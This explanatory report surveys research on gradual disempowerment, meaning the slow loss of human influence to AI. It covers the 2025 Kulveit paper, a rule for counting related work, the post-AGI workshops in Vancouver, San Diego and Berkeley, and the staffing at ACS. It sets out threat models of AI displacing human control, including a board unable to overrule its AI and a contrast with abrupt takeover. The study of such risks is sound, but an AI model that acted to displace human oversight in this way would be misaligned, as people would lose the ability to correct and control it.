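# Workshops, research groups and funding for gradual disempowerment research in 2025

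## What gradual disempowerment means and what counts as work on it

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. The term comes from a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published in January 2025. Until then, discussion of catastrophic risk from AI had dealt mostly with deliberate misuse and AI systems that abruptly turn on their makers. The paper describes a route to a similar outcome that doesn't require any AI system to plot against people.

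Workshops, jobs, grants and fellowships followed under the same name. How many people and how much money they involved depends a good deal on what counts as work on gradual disempowerment. Deciding that requires knowing the argument, because much of AI research relates to some part of it.

### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that today's economies and governments are fairly well aligned with human interests, meaning that on the whole they reward and produce what people want. People maintain this alignment partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on human labour and thinking, so a government that starves its population eventually loses the people it needs to work, fight and administer. They call this an implicit form of alignment and remark that it is hard to notice because nobody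 has ever seen a society without it.

AI weakens both holds. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become the more competitive choice in almost every role, including paid work, decision-making, art and companionship. A firm or ministry that keeps people on out of principle loses ground to one that doesn't, so even organisations that dislike the change are under pressure to make it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates the sequence with a scenario. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. Nobody feels disempowered at this stage, and rivals copy the early adopters, who are doing well. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI had the better strategy.

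Once people are no longer necessary, the systems can drift away from what people want. In the economy, people who earn no wages also lose the influence they had as customers. In culture, media companies can use AI to make more addictive material, which changes what audiences want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a voice, and AI gives it more power over what they think and do. AI also worsens existing faults. Where a system rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees did.

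Kulveit and colleagues argue that links between the economy, culture and politics could keep people from noticing gradual disempowerment and stopping it. If a country tries to protect human jobs by law, for example, the companies that gain from replacing workers can spend part of that gain on lobbying and swaying public opinion. If the law then weakens, they replace more workers and have more to spend. Culture and politics might otherwise correct the problem, but they are under pressure from the same source as the economy.

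At the end of the process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to keep themselves alive. *Gradual Disempowerment* classes that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential. It acknowledges that past regimes seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide, but argues that their need for people limited them and that AI could remove this limit. It also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing all this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Most technical AI safety researchers work on that problem, so the claim matters when counting how many people work on gradual disempowerment.

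### Neighbouring ideas

In an AI takeover, AI systems deliberately seize power from humans, usually quickly. In gradual disempowerment, the AI systems may follow instructions throughout, while the people giving those instructions hand over control little by little, for reasons that make sense to each of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, puts the Kulveit paper and a 2025 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in one new class, which it contrasts with accounts of sudden takeover.

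The line between gradual disempowerment and power concentration is harder to draw. Power concentration is the risk that a small group of people uses AI to gain control over everyone else. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) is the 80,000 Hours profile of that risk. In a post introducing it, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar names gradual disempowerment, alongside deliberate power grabs, as one of the dynamics that could bring it about. She also reports that people in the field disagree, with some worrying mainly about a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company taking over, and others about economic forces that favour the few without anyone aiming at power. In the Kulveit argument there need not be any human winners, because the board and the minister lose control along with everybody else.

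The "intelligence curse" of Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine falls between the two ideas. Their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* defines it as the loss of incentive to invest in people that will occur once states, companies and other powerful actors have general AI to do the work. They model it on the resource curse, the tendency of states that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens' welfare because they do not depend on taxing them. The series overlaps heavily with the economic and political parts of the Kulveit argument. Culture is the main gap. In the discussion of the series on the forum LessWrong, one of the two wrote that it covers culture only in passing and referred readers to *Gradual Disempowerment* for the rest.

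Much of this thinking is older than the name. 80,000 Hours lists related works that include Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, from 2019, and a 2023 survey of society-wide risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. So some people who now work on gradual disempowerment were already working on it before January 2025, under another name or none.

### The research the paper asked for

Kulveit and colleagues sorted their proposals into four areas. The first is measuring how much influence humans and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, and working out which changes would serve as early warnings. The second is limiting the influence of AI, for example through rules that require human oversight, progressive taxes on revenue from AI, and cultural norms that favour human agency. The third is strengthening human control directly, with sturdier democratic procedures, AI systems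 that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent a person's interests and can still compete with other AI systems. The fourth and most speculative is aligning whole systems, which they call ecosystem alignment. This means working out how a civilisation made up of many people, institutions and AI systems, rather than a single AI system, could keep serving human values.

The breadth of this list makes it easy to overcount work on gradual disempowerment. Thousands of people already work on human oversight, tax policy, democratic reform or the inner workings of AI models, and nearly all of them would do so even if nobody had written the paper. Working on a listed remedy is therefore weak evidence that someone has gradual disempowerment in mind.

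After academic review, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences in its field, accepted the paper for its July 2025 meeting as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. The published version (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is eleven pages long and has a blunter title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Acceptance put the argument before machine learning researchers, but it brought no money or staff. The January text, the conference version and the authors' website are all the same piece of work.

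### A rule for counting

The rule has three levels. It applies to individual posts, grants, events and papers, but not to organisations, because most of them do several things.

Labelled work is anything whose own description names gradual disempowerment, which anyone can check by reading the advertisement, grant page or abstract. The test's weakness is that anyone can use the term, and a fashionable term attracts people who would have done much the same work without it. By 19 October 2026 the term had reached general news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. That article is imperfect evidence of spontaneous interest, because its reporter held a fellowship from a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI.

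Closely related work studies the same mechanisms under another name. To qualify, a project must study how replacing people with AI changes the reasons institutions have to serve people, or how much say people have over institutions. Research on wages and tax revenue after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) qualifies, as do most work on the intelligence curse and studies of how automation weakens the checks on a government. A study of how to stop a general from staging a coup with AI weapons does not qualify, although it belongs to research on power concentration. Some cases will remain arguable, so the totals for labelled and closely related work must be separate.

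Everything else in the field is general AI safety work and is not counted in the total. That includes research on deceptive AI systems, on tests for dangerous abilities and on most regulation, even when the people doing it mention gradual disempowerment as one of several reasons.

Two surveys of AI safety show how much estimates of the field's size depend on these boundaries. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put technical work at the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff and non-technical work at about 500 more. It counted organisations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, and one reader objected that dozens were missing. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, from the consultancy Arb Research, divides technical work into research agendas, none of which is called gradual disempowerment. The closest is *Aligning what?*, which includes institutions,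 markets and cultures among the things to align. The review estimates that the equivalent of 5 to 10 full-time staff work on this agenda and names Kulveit among those involved.

Neither zero nor 5 to 10 is a reliable figure for work on gradual disempowerment. A search for the label finds nothing in the review's list of agendas, but the entry clearly includes work in the spirit of ecosystem alignment. It also includes theories of intelligent agency that have little to do with people losing influence. The reviewers left out policy and strategy, where much of the rest of the paper's agenda lies. They used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. One commenter reported that the outputs listed under a different agenda had titles that matched no real paper.

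Lists of organisations also differ. 80,000 Hours names four places where someone might do research on gradual disempowerment: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (which led the work on the original paper), Forethought, Rethink Priorities and the funder Coefficient Giving. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* treats gradual disempowerment, the intelligence curse and AI-enabled coups as one subject and names three organisations working on it, of which only Forethought is also on the 80,000 Hours list.

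### What to count within each level

A post or grant can belong to the subject without adding much to it. Only filled posts count as staff, because an advertisement shows only an intention to hire, and the post may stay empty. Even a filled post may not increase the number of researchers, since the person hired may have left a similar job at another employer.

Headcount can be four or more times the number of full-time equivalents. Ten fellows who work full time for twelve weeks are listed as ten people on a programme's website, but they supply 10 × 12/52, or about 2.3, years of full-time work. A professor who supervises two of them for an hour a week adds almost nothing to that total, but may be listed as a mentor in three programmes and as an author elsewhere. Headcount is the right measure of how many people have come into contact with the subject, but full-time equivalents are a better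 measure of how much work gets done.

Funders tend to announce money before they pay it. A call for proposals, which invites applications for money on stated subjects, may advertise a large total of which gradual disempowerment research receives only a small part. The funder then recommends grants and pays them later, often over two or three years. With a matching pledge, the funder pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. If a funder pledges to match donations one-for-one up to $500,000 and the group raises $100,000, the funder pays $100,000. The amount paid is therefore the better figure to use. If a funder publishes only its recommendations, the sum should be labelled as recommended.

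The hardest choice is which money and staff to count as additional, meaning that they would not have gone to the subject without the new interest in it. No document records what a researcher would have done otherwise, so the best available evidence is indirect. It includes what she published before 2025, whether her employer created her post or retitled an existing one, and whether a grant was larger than the one it replaced. Any estimate of additional work therefore has to be a range, usually a wide one.

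Three invented cases show how the rule works.

A university laboratory advertises two posts "on gradual disempowerment" and fills one on 1 September 2025 with a political scientist who previously studied voter turnout. She spends half her time on the subject and half on teaching. This is labelled work, and it counts as one person and 0.5 full-time equivalents, or about 0.17 of a working year by the end of December. All of it is probably additional, because the laboratory created the post and she came from another subject. The unfilled post is not counted yet.

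An economics institute has studied wages and public revenue after AGI since 2023, on $100,000 a year. In 2025 its funder recommends $300,000 over three years for the same programme and pays the first $100,000. The grant counts as closely related work, and none of the $100,000 paid is additional, because the institute's annual budget hasn't changed. In 2026 the institute rewrites the programme's description to mention gradual disempowerment, which makes it labelled work. A count of labelled work alone would then show a new entrant with six-figure funding, though the same economists are doing the same research on the same budget.

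For example, a safety organisation with twenty full-time staff might receive $2 million for the year as general support, meaning a grant that is not tied to one project. One of its researchers spends a quarter of the year on a paper about gradual disempowerment. The paper is labelled work and represents 0.25 full-time equivalents. The grant is general AI safety money, and at most the researcher's share of it, $25,000 (0.25/20 of $2 million), can be assigned to gradual disempowerment. Counting the whole grant would overstate the funding by a factor of eighty. If she would otherwise have written about AI takeover, her three months are additional, but the money is not, because the funder would have paid it either way.

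## The workshops in Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley

Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, and in July four of its six authors ran a workshop in Vancouver on the questions it raised. Schaeffer (2025) names the four as David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, a set of notes from the audience. A second workshop followed in San Diego in December and a third in Berkeley in May 2026. The first two took place alongside ICML and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), two of the main machine learning conferences, so researchers already in town could easily attend.

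All three announcements describe the subject as "post-AGI", meaning the world after AGI exists, and none uses the words "gradual disempowerment". Under the counting rule, the series is therefore closely related work, even though people who wrote the original paper started it.

| | Vancouver | San Diego | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria | Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance | 3rd Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria |
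| Date | 14 July 2025 | 3 December 2025 | 23–24 May 2026 |
| Organisers | Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas, Kulveit | Duvenaud, Douglas, Kulveit, Stephen Casper, Maria Kostylew | Not stated in the announcement |
| Backer | Schwartz Reisman Institute | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Admission | Expression-of-interest form | Free, by application and invitation | Expression-of-interest form |
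| Speakers | 13 gave talks | 9 in the draft programme | 10 announced, one tentatively |
| Attendance | Not stated in either recap | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Cost | Not stated in either recap | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |

The only named backer is the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, where Duvenaud holds a chair. The institute supported the Vancouver event, according to its recap, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025). That support could have been cash, staff time or help with publicity, and the recap gives no sum. The institute already backed Duvenaud's work, so some of the support may not have been additional. Admission to the San Diego event was free, so someone other than the audience must have paid for the room, but the announcement doesn't name them.

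### Vancouver

The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), asked how to safeguard human interests once AI surpasses human abilities. An equilibrium here is an arrangement that competition and other pressures don't push a society out of. The organisers wanted to know which good equilibria exist, if any. They also asked whether giving each person a loyal AI would be enough to solve global coordination problems, and whether Malthusian conditions, in which populations grow until resources run short, would make it hard to keep values that confer no competitive advantage.

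Thirteen people spoke. Five worked or studied at universities, including a political scientist and a legal scholar, and seven came from other organisations, mostly ones concerned with AI policy or safety. Richard Ngo appeared without an affiliation. The recordings total 127 minutes, including 52 minutes for the two keynotes. Ten of the other eleven talks last between five and eight minutes.

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the first keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?". He delivered a longer version in San Francisco the same month, and *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025) contains the full argument. He begins by saying that power wins competitions and that power is not the same thing as goodness. If giving up some goodness for power always makes an agent more likely to win, then enough competition could erode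 leisure, beauty, care for the weak and even consciousness, since all of these take resources.

He thinks it is already clear that humans themselves can't compete, because in the long run AI will do almost every job more efficiently than a biological human. He expects that keeping human labour central to the economy would take massive constraints on competition. But a person's values can direct work that somebody else does. A parent who hires a security guard to protect their child supplies the values, while the guard supplies the labour. AI systems might likewise earn money and fight wars on people's behalf, which would keep human values competitive even if human workers were not.

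That hope depends partly on technical alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Carlsmith calls the extra resources this takes the "alignment tax". He then supposes that researchers have reduced the tax to zero, and argues that good values might still be a disadvantage in themselves. He suggests this is the clearest way to express what people find frightening in papers such as *Gradual Disempowerment*.

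Much then depends on the kind of competition. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things, so each has reason to make a deal. Carlsmith calls this a negative-sum dynamic and is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such deals easier. He is more worried about failures of Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how they use them at the end. For example, someone competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can fight and trade exactly as it does, then use the resources for something better.

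The copying fails against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some purpose, even making paperclips, would refuse and fall behind. A deal is also impossible, because the locust wants the burning itself. Carlsmith lists less exotic cases too. Decent agents may refuse to lie or use methods that cause suffering, and they may have frail humans to protect. Careless agents may save time by not asking whether their methods are wrong.

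His answer is to prevent or limit the competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by capping military power. This also alarms him, because whoever enforces such limits could become a tyrant or end growth and discovery. The size of the danger is hard to estimate. Consciousness and cooperation may be useful enough to survive hard competition, in which case a locust's world would still have some value, and the physics of space warfare may favour defenders. One reader of the version Carlsmith posted on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but wanted serious countermeasures if attackers turned out to have the advantage.

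Carlsmith's talk starts roughly where the Kulveit argument ends. He assumes that nobody needs human workers any more and looks at the very long term. Whether the talk meets the definition of closely related work is debatable.

Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, stayed much closer to the paper. In joint work with Allan Dafoe, he argued that technological competition can force states to treat their own citizens worse. According to Schaeffer's notes, the argument starts from the premise that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how the society fares against its rivals. Over time, competition therefore selects institutions for performance rather than for welfare. If competition is strong enough, a technology that looks harmless can lower wellbeing by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare.

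Schaeffer wrote in these notes that he couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The remark is unkind, but it points to a difficulty in the argument. Few people would dispute that institutions affect both welfare and national strength, but the conclusion also requires that the new technology reward states for caring less about welfare. For most of the twentieth century one could have argued the opposite, since industrial states gained from having healthy and educated workers.

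Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) spoke next, in direct reply. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the successful ones survive or attract imitators. He argued that when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

An invented example shows that the two claims are compatible. Suppose two states each choose whether to keep or cut welfare. If both keep it, each scores 3, and if both cut it, each scores 1. If only one cuts it, that state scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state then scores higher by cutting, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both cut and each scores 1. Now suppose that neglecting its population weakens a state, so that cutting alone scores 2 instead of 4. Neither state gains by cutting welfare while the other keeps it, so both keeping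 it is an equilibrium. But if both have already cut welfare, neither gains by restoring it alone, because its score would drop from 1 to 0.

Patell's result therefore shows that a good outcome can be stable, but not that states will reach it. It also covers only two states, which might fit a world dominated by the United States and China but leaves open what happens with three or more. The Kulveit argument applies to the reward for cutting alone, which rises from 2 back towards 4 as AI makes states less dependent on their people.

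Several shorter talks also dealt with economic and political power. Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust, which works on the economic disruption from advanced AI, described scenarios that vary by whether AI assists or replaces workers and by how widely people can use it. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities help states and which help citizens. He said the politically dangerous features are mass data collection, opaque reasoning, decisions with no human involved and speeds too fast for democratic oversight. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation discussed upgrading democratic institutions with tools such as AI delegates.

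Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented one of the few empirical projects. He studied a loop in which text from language models influences what people write, which may eventually entrench a particular belief or practice. Ngo's keynote was mostly about ideals. He expects future beings to differ enormously in power and proposed the parent-child relationship as a model for treating weaker ones well.

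Other talks were less closely connected to gradual disempowerment. Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke about the dangers of capable AI models that anyone can download. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the research organisation Transluce, proposed filling the internet with examples of AI behaving well so that later models would learn from them. Under the counting rule, both subjects are general AI safety, so not all thirteen talks count as work on gradual disempowerment, even though the event itself qualifies.

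### Duvenaud's verdict

In August 2025 Duvenaud, an organiser of the workshop, published a downbeat *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* on LessWrong. He thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which AI arrives and human interests remain respected. He described the best available plan as "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The second half of that plan depends on people keeping what they own when they no longer earn anything and those in power have little need of them.

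The verdict is one person's, and the format made it likely, because a speaker with six minutes can't lay out a full path to a good future. Duvenaud regretted not having pressed the speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible-sounding ones. He was also trying to build a field, which gave him a reason to stress how little existed. Still, an organiser advertising his workshop would more naturally have claimed that it made progress, so his statement is good evidence that the field was at a very early stage in mid-2025.

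Duvenaud had hoped the workshop would make more people realise that there was no plan, but he also worried that it would instead make experts look as if they were calmly handling the situation. He thought an event devoted to the absence of a plan would be unproductive and attract little notice, and he asked readers how to solve this problem.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's recap mentions that fear near the top, but it is more reassuring overall than Duvenaud's own post. It omits his line about asking AI what to do, and follows his verdict with a call to gather experts and build a new field of research. Its reflections begin with the value of bringing diverse perspectives together. A funder who read only the recap might reasonably conclude that a capable group had the problem under control.

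### San Diego

*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) announced the second meeting on 28 October. The workshop's new title follows the three parts of society that the Kulveit paper examines, with governance in place of the state. Participants were to assume that AI will eventually transform the world and that people will be able to control or align it, and then to ask what comes next. They did not have to believe the second assumption, which set AI takeover aside so that they could concentrate on the economic and political problems.

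The questions were more concrete than in Vancouver. On economics, the organisers asked which ways of redistributing economic power would be politically stable once machines can do essentially all important work. On culture, they asked about AI companions and art that people find more compelling than the human alternative, and what might happen if AI systems develop their own culture. On governance, they asked how to keep people involved in decisions that machines make faster and better. The day included talks, lightly moderated group discussions and time for one-to-one conversations.

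No speaker in Vancouver came from a commercial AI developer, but four of the nine speakers in the draft San Diego programme did: Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Ivan Vendrov of Midjourney. The others included the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future. Yelizarova returned with a talk on what a universal basic income would involve.

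Some of the titles come close to the Kulveit argument. Gabriel's subject was resisting disempowerment, and Deger Turan, who co-wrote the Kulveit paper and heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, was to speak on "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control". Millidge asked when competition leads to values that people would recognise, which continues Carlsmith's question. Tamkin's title concerned the difference between automating work and helping people do it. This difference is important for gradual disempowerment, but economists and AI companies would study it anyway.

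Duvenaud's August list for San Diego had twelve speakers, two of them tentative. By the October draft, four were no longer listed, including the physicist Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and one new speaker had been added. The Vancouver line-up also changed. Emmett Shear of Softmax and Rif A. Saurous of Google appeared in the early announcement but were not among the thirteen who spoke. Counts taken from announcements are therefore approximate, including the total of nine for San Diego.

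### Berkeley

The third workshop lasted two days and took place at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. There was no large machine learning conference nearby, so people had to come for the subject itself, which makes the longer programme a modest sign of growing interest. The strength of that sign depends on attendance, which the announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), does not give.

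The workshop's three themes were political economy, the role of AI in society, and cultural and moral change. AI systems themselves received more attention than before. The organisers asked how AI systems will think about themselves, what it would look like for them to be independent economic actors, and where their values will come from. They also asked whether any stable political order preserves human values that confer no competitive advantage. The Vancouver workshop had begun with almost the same question ten months earlier.

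The ten announced speakers included established AI safety researchers, such as Christiano, Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple, and people who work on AI policy, such as Samuel Hammond, Seb Krier and Anton Leicht. Michael Muthukrishna studies how cultures evolve, a subject that the Kulveit argument relies on but that had been scarce in the series. Sean Lavelle's subject was AGI and military instability. Ajeya Cotra was listed as tentative for Berkeley, as she had been on Duvenaud's list for San Diego.

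Christiano's title, "A typical, reasonably-good future", sounds like an answer to Duvenaud's complaint that nobody had described one. Krier's "Coasian Bargaining at Scale" refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle many conflicts by bargaining if the costs of bargaining are low enough. "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI", by David Krueger, another author of the Kulveit paper, is instead about how to stop AGI from arriving. The titles suggest that speakers had begun to offer competing answers, but they are weak evidence of how good those answers are.

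### Events with similar names

P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026) is separate from the series, though easily mistaken for part of it. It took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Rio de Janeiro on 26 April 2026, a month before the Berkeley workshop. None of the six organisers listed on ICLR's page for the workshop wrote the Kulveit paper or organised the Vancouver or San Diego meetings. The organisers asked which research will stay relevant once AGI is widely available, a question mostly about the future of science.

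This was an official part of the conference, with a place in its schedule. The organisers invited submissions of up to four pages, according to P-AGI's *Call For Papers*, and reviewers judged them without knowing who had written them. Duvenaud and his colleagues ran their San Diego meeting separately from NeurIPS, chose the audience themselves and told applicants that they needn't register for the conference. The Vancouver workshop was also independent, although Schaeffer's title places it "at ICML 2025". ICML's acceptance of the Kulveit paper is better evidence of academic recognition than either meeting, because holding them near ICML and NeurIPS didn't mean that the conferences endorsed the subject.

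The ICLR workshop's broad scope included governance, machine consciousness and computational creativity. Jeff Clune's invited talk, *Open-Ended, Quality Diversity, and AI-Generating Algorithms in the Era of Foundation Models* (2026), was about methods for building AI. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein offered career advice in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2026). The workshop as a whole does not qualify as closely related work, though an individual paper on governance might.

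Other neighbouring events are harder to classify. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop*, on 1 and 2 December 2025, was a general AI safety meeting in the same city and week as the second post-AGI workshop. Kasirzadeh is listed on both events' pages, so a combined list would need to count her only once. On 11 December, economists, technologists, investors and policymakers discussed the economics of transformative AI at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's event for *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2*. Some of that work is closely related to gradual disempowerment research but goes by another name, and the lab is an established one with its own reasons for doing it.

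Two events held alongside ICML in Seoul in July 2026 covered parts of the subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* report describes a workshop on 5 July about using AI to strengthen democratic decision-making, which the foundation ran with the Foresight Institute and support from the Future of Life Institute. The Foresight Institute's *After AGI* workshop was about spreading the benefits of powerful AI, and started from the optimistic visions published by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Beatrice Erkers, who leads the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme, had spoken in Vancouver, so some influence is plausible, but the institute was promoting positive visions of the future before the Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley workshops began.

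No public sign of a fourth workshop in the original series had appeared by early December 2026. The Vancouver and San Diego workshops were less than five months apart, and the Berkeley workshop came less than six months after San Diego. More than six months have passed since Berkeley. The series may have slowed, but three dates are weak evidence of a regular schedule, and the organisers of an invitation-only meeting have little need to advertise it widely.

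### What a speaker list can show

The Vancouver talks and the two later programmes contain 32 speaking slots, filled by 31 people because Yelizarova has two. One of the 31 is tentative. With Turan in San Diego and Krueger in Berkeley, the Kulveit paper's six authors have all been involved in the series as organisers or announced speakers. These numbers are good evidence that the authors could interest people well outside their own circle, including economists and staff at large AI companies.

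The workshops are poor evidence of how many people work on gradual disempowerment. Vendrov's talk doesn't make Midjourney, best known for its image-generation software, a centre of research on human influence. Casper could have given his Vancouver talk at almost any AI safety meeting. Carlsmith's employer at the time was one of the field's largest funders, but his keynote isn't evidence that it funded work on the subject. Christiano and Critch were already writing about gradual disempowerment before 2025, so their inclusion on the Berkeley list isn't by itself evidence of additional work.

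Organisers also invite people they already know or admire, so a distinguished list of speakers partly reflects their contacts. Speakers may accept because the trip is short or the company is good. Some attend in order to disagree, as Patell did with MacInnes.

By a rough calculation, the workshops took up little working time. If every speaker spent a full week on preparation and travel, the 32 places would add up to about 0.6 of a year of full-time work, spread over ten months. Fifty people attending all four days would add 200 days, or 0.8 of a year at 250 working days a year. Both assumptions are guesses, and the attendance figure could be much too high or too low. If the audience were twice as large, the total would still be only a little over two years, not counting the organisers' time.

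## The research groups and the people they employ

Research jobs account for far more working time than workshops. One researcher employed for a year probably works more hours than all the speakers at the three post-AGI workshops spent preparing for and attending them. The employer most closely tied to gradual disempowerment is the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) in Prague, which led the work on the original paper and later advertised a job with the term in its title.

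### ACS before the paper

Jan Kulveit, a physicist by training, and Tomáš Gavenčiak, a theoretical computer scientist, set up ACS in 2022. It belongs to the Center for Theoretical Studies (CTS), a small institute at Charles University whose members work on subjects ranging from phenomenology to macroecology. A nonprofit supports the group alongside the university, giving it more flexibility and allowing it to offer competitive pay. Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech were the group's first collaborators. Kulveit previously worked on AI alignment and existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

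The group's original agenda started from what its founders called alignment interfaces, the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI company and its AI system, or the company and its government. The founders thought most researchers studied one boundary and assumed that the problems at the others were separate, or that a well-aligned AI would solve them later. They expected the problems to interact strongly. For example, an AI that is good at understanding and persuading people would affect politics even if its developers had aligned it.

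ACS began with three projects. The first, hierarchical agency, concerned agents made up of other agents, such as a company and its employees or a country and its politicians. Game theory is well developed for relations between agents at the same level, such as two rival companies, but the founders saw no equally good theory of how a whole relates to its parts. They gave the example of a group that turns its followers into cultists, which makes the group more able to pursue its own goals and the followers less able to pursue theirs.

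The second project was about people whose own wishes conflict. Aligning an AI with such a person can mean several incompatible things, and an AI that seems to succeed may have a reason to make the person more consistent, which the founders considered potentially dangerous. The third project was about an ecosystem of many AI systems, none powerful enough to take over. Protecting human values there would differ from controlling a single powerful AI, and patterns might emerge in the ecosystem that behave as if they had goals of their own.

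Much of the gradual disempowerment argument fits into this agenda. A state that stops serving its citizens is a whole in conflict with its parts, and the third project, which returns in the 2025 paper as ecosystem alignment, had already set aside takeover by a single AI. The founders thanked Nora Ammann for her help in 2022, and named a research programme by Andrew Critch and David Krueger as one of the closest to their own. Ammann and Krueger later co-wrote the paper with Kulveit. The work that Kulveit and Gavenčiak do on the subject therefore mostly continues earlier work, and little of their time on it should count as additional.

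When ACS launched, one commenter objected that the boundary between developers and a single AI system is far harder and deadlier than all the others, and that people were turning to problems that looked more solvable because nobody knew how to make progress on the hard one. If the commenter is right, AI safety loses a technical researcher whenever one moves to gradual disempowerment. The Kulveit paper argues that aligning each AI system isn't enough, but this answers only part of the objection, because somebody still has to do that work.

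### How many people ACS has

Six people contribute to CTS's research on AI, according to its undated web page *Natural and artificial intelligence*, which was online in December 2025. Kulveit coordinates the work, and the others are Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Ammann and Marek Hudík. The page covers research on advanced AI systems, their interactions with each other and with people, and models of AI risk. It doesn't mention gradual disempowerment or give anyone's hours or start date.

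Charles University's staff register for CTS included Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Hudík in October 2025. Ammann and Böhm were missing from their alphabetical places in that register and in the list of members that CTS had online in April 2026. The nonprofit may have employed them, or they may have had jobs elsewhere and collaborated with the group. Counting only university employees could therefore leave out members of ACS, but counting all six as full-time staff could include people whom ACS doesn't pay.

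Even Kulveit works on more than gradual disempowerment. In May 2025, four months after the paper appeared, his LessWrong profile listed four research interests: alignment in messy systems of humans and AIs, mathematical theories of cooperation, active inference (a theory of how minds predict and act) and bounded rationality. The first covers gradual disempowerment, but the other three are broader. In the last week of December 2024, he published two posts, one on the psychology of language models and the other on giving AI assistants a way to contact their developers directly. By October 2026 he was also on the senior editorial board of the Alignment Journal, which publishes research on understanding and steering AI systems.

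If Kulveit spends half his working time on gradual disempowerment and the other five contributors each spend a tenth, together they supply one full-time equivalent. If he spends three-quarters of his time on it and the others each spend half, they supply 3.25. Both sets of shares are guesses consistent with the list of six names.

### The October 2025 recruitment

On 23 October 2025, ACS advertised several full-time research positions on contracts of one to two years. The positions could be based in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area and paid $80,000–300,000, presumably a year. Kulveit (2025) described three kinds of role in *ACS is hiring* but did not say how many people the group wanted for each.

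| Role | Work described | Level under the counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow | Economic modelling, theory of interactions among many agents, historical analysis or other work on how civilisations change | Labelled work |
| LLM Psychology & Sociology Researcher | Experiments on how large language models (LLMs) understand themselves, behave in groups and spread ideologies to one another | Mostly general AI safety |
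| AI Psychology & Agent Foundations ML Researcher | Turning ideas about AI psychology into machine learning (ML) experiments | General AI safety |

The second role is a borderline case. Ideologies that spread among AI systems could reduce human influence over culture, so a project might qualify as closely related work depending on its topic, but a study of whether a language model can describe its own internal states would not. Counting the whole recruitment drive as gradual disempowerment work would therefore overstate the amount of such work, perhaps by a factor of three if ACS wanted one person of each kind.

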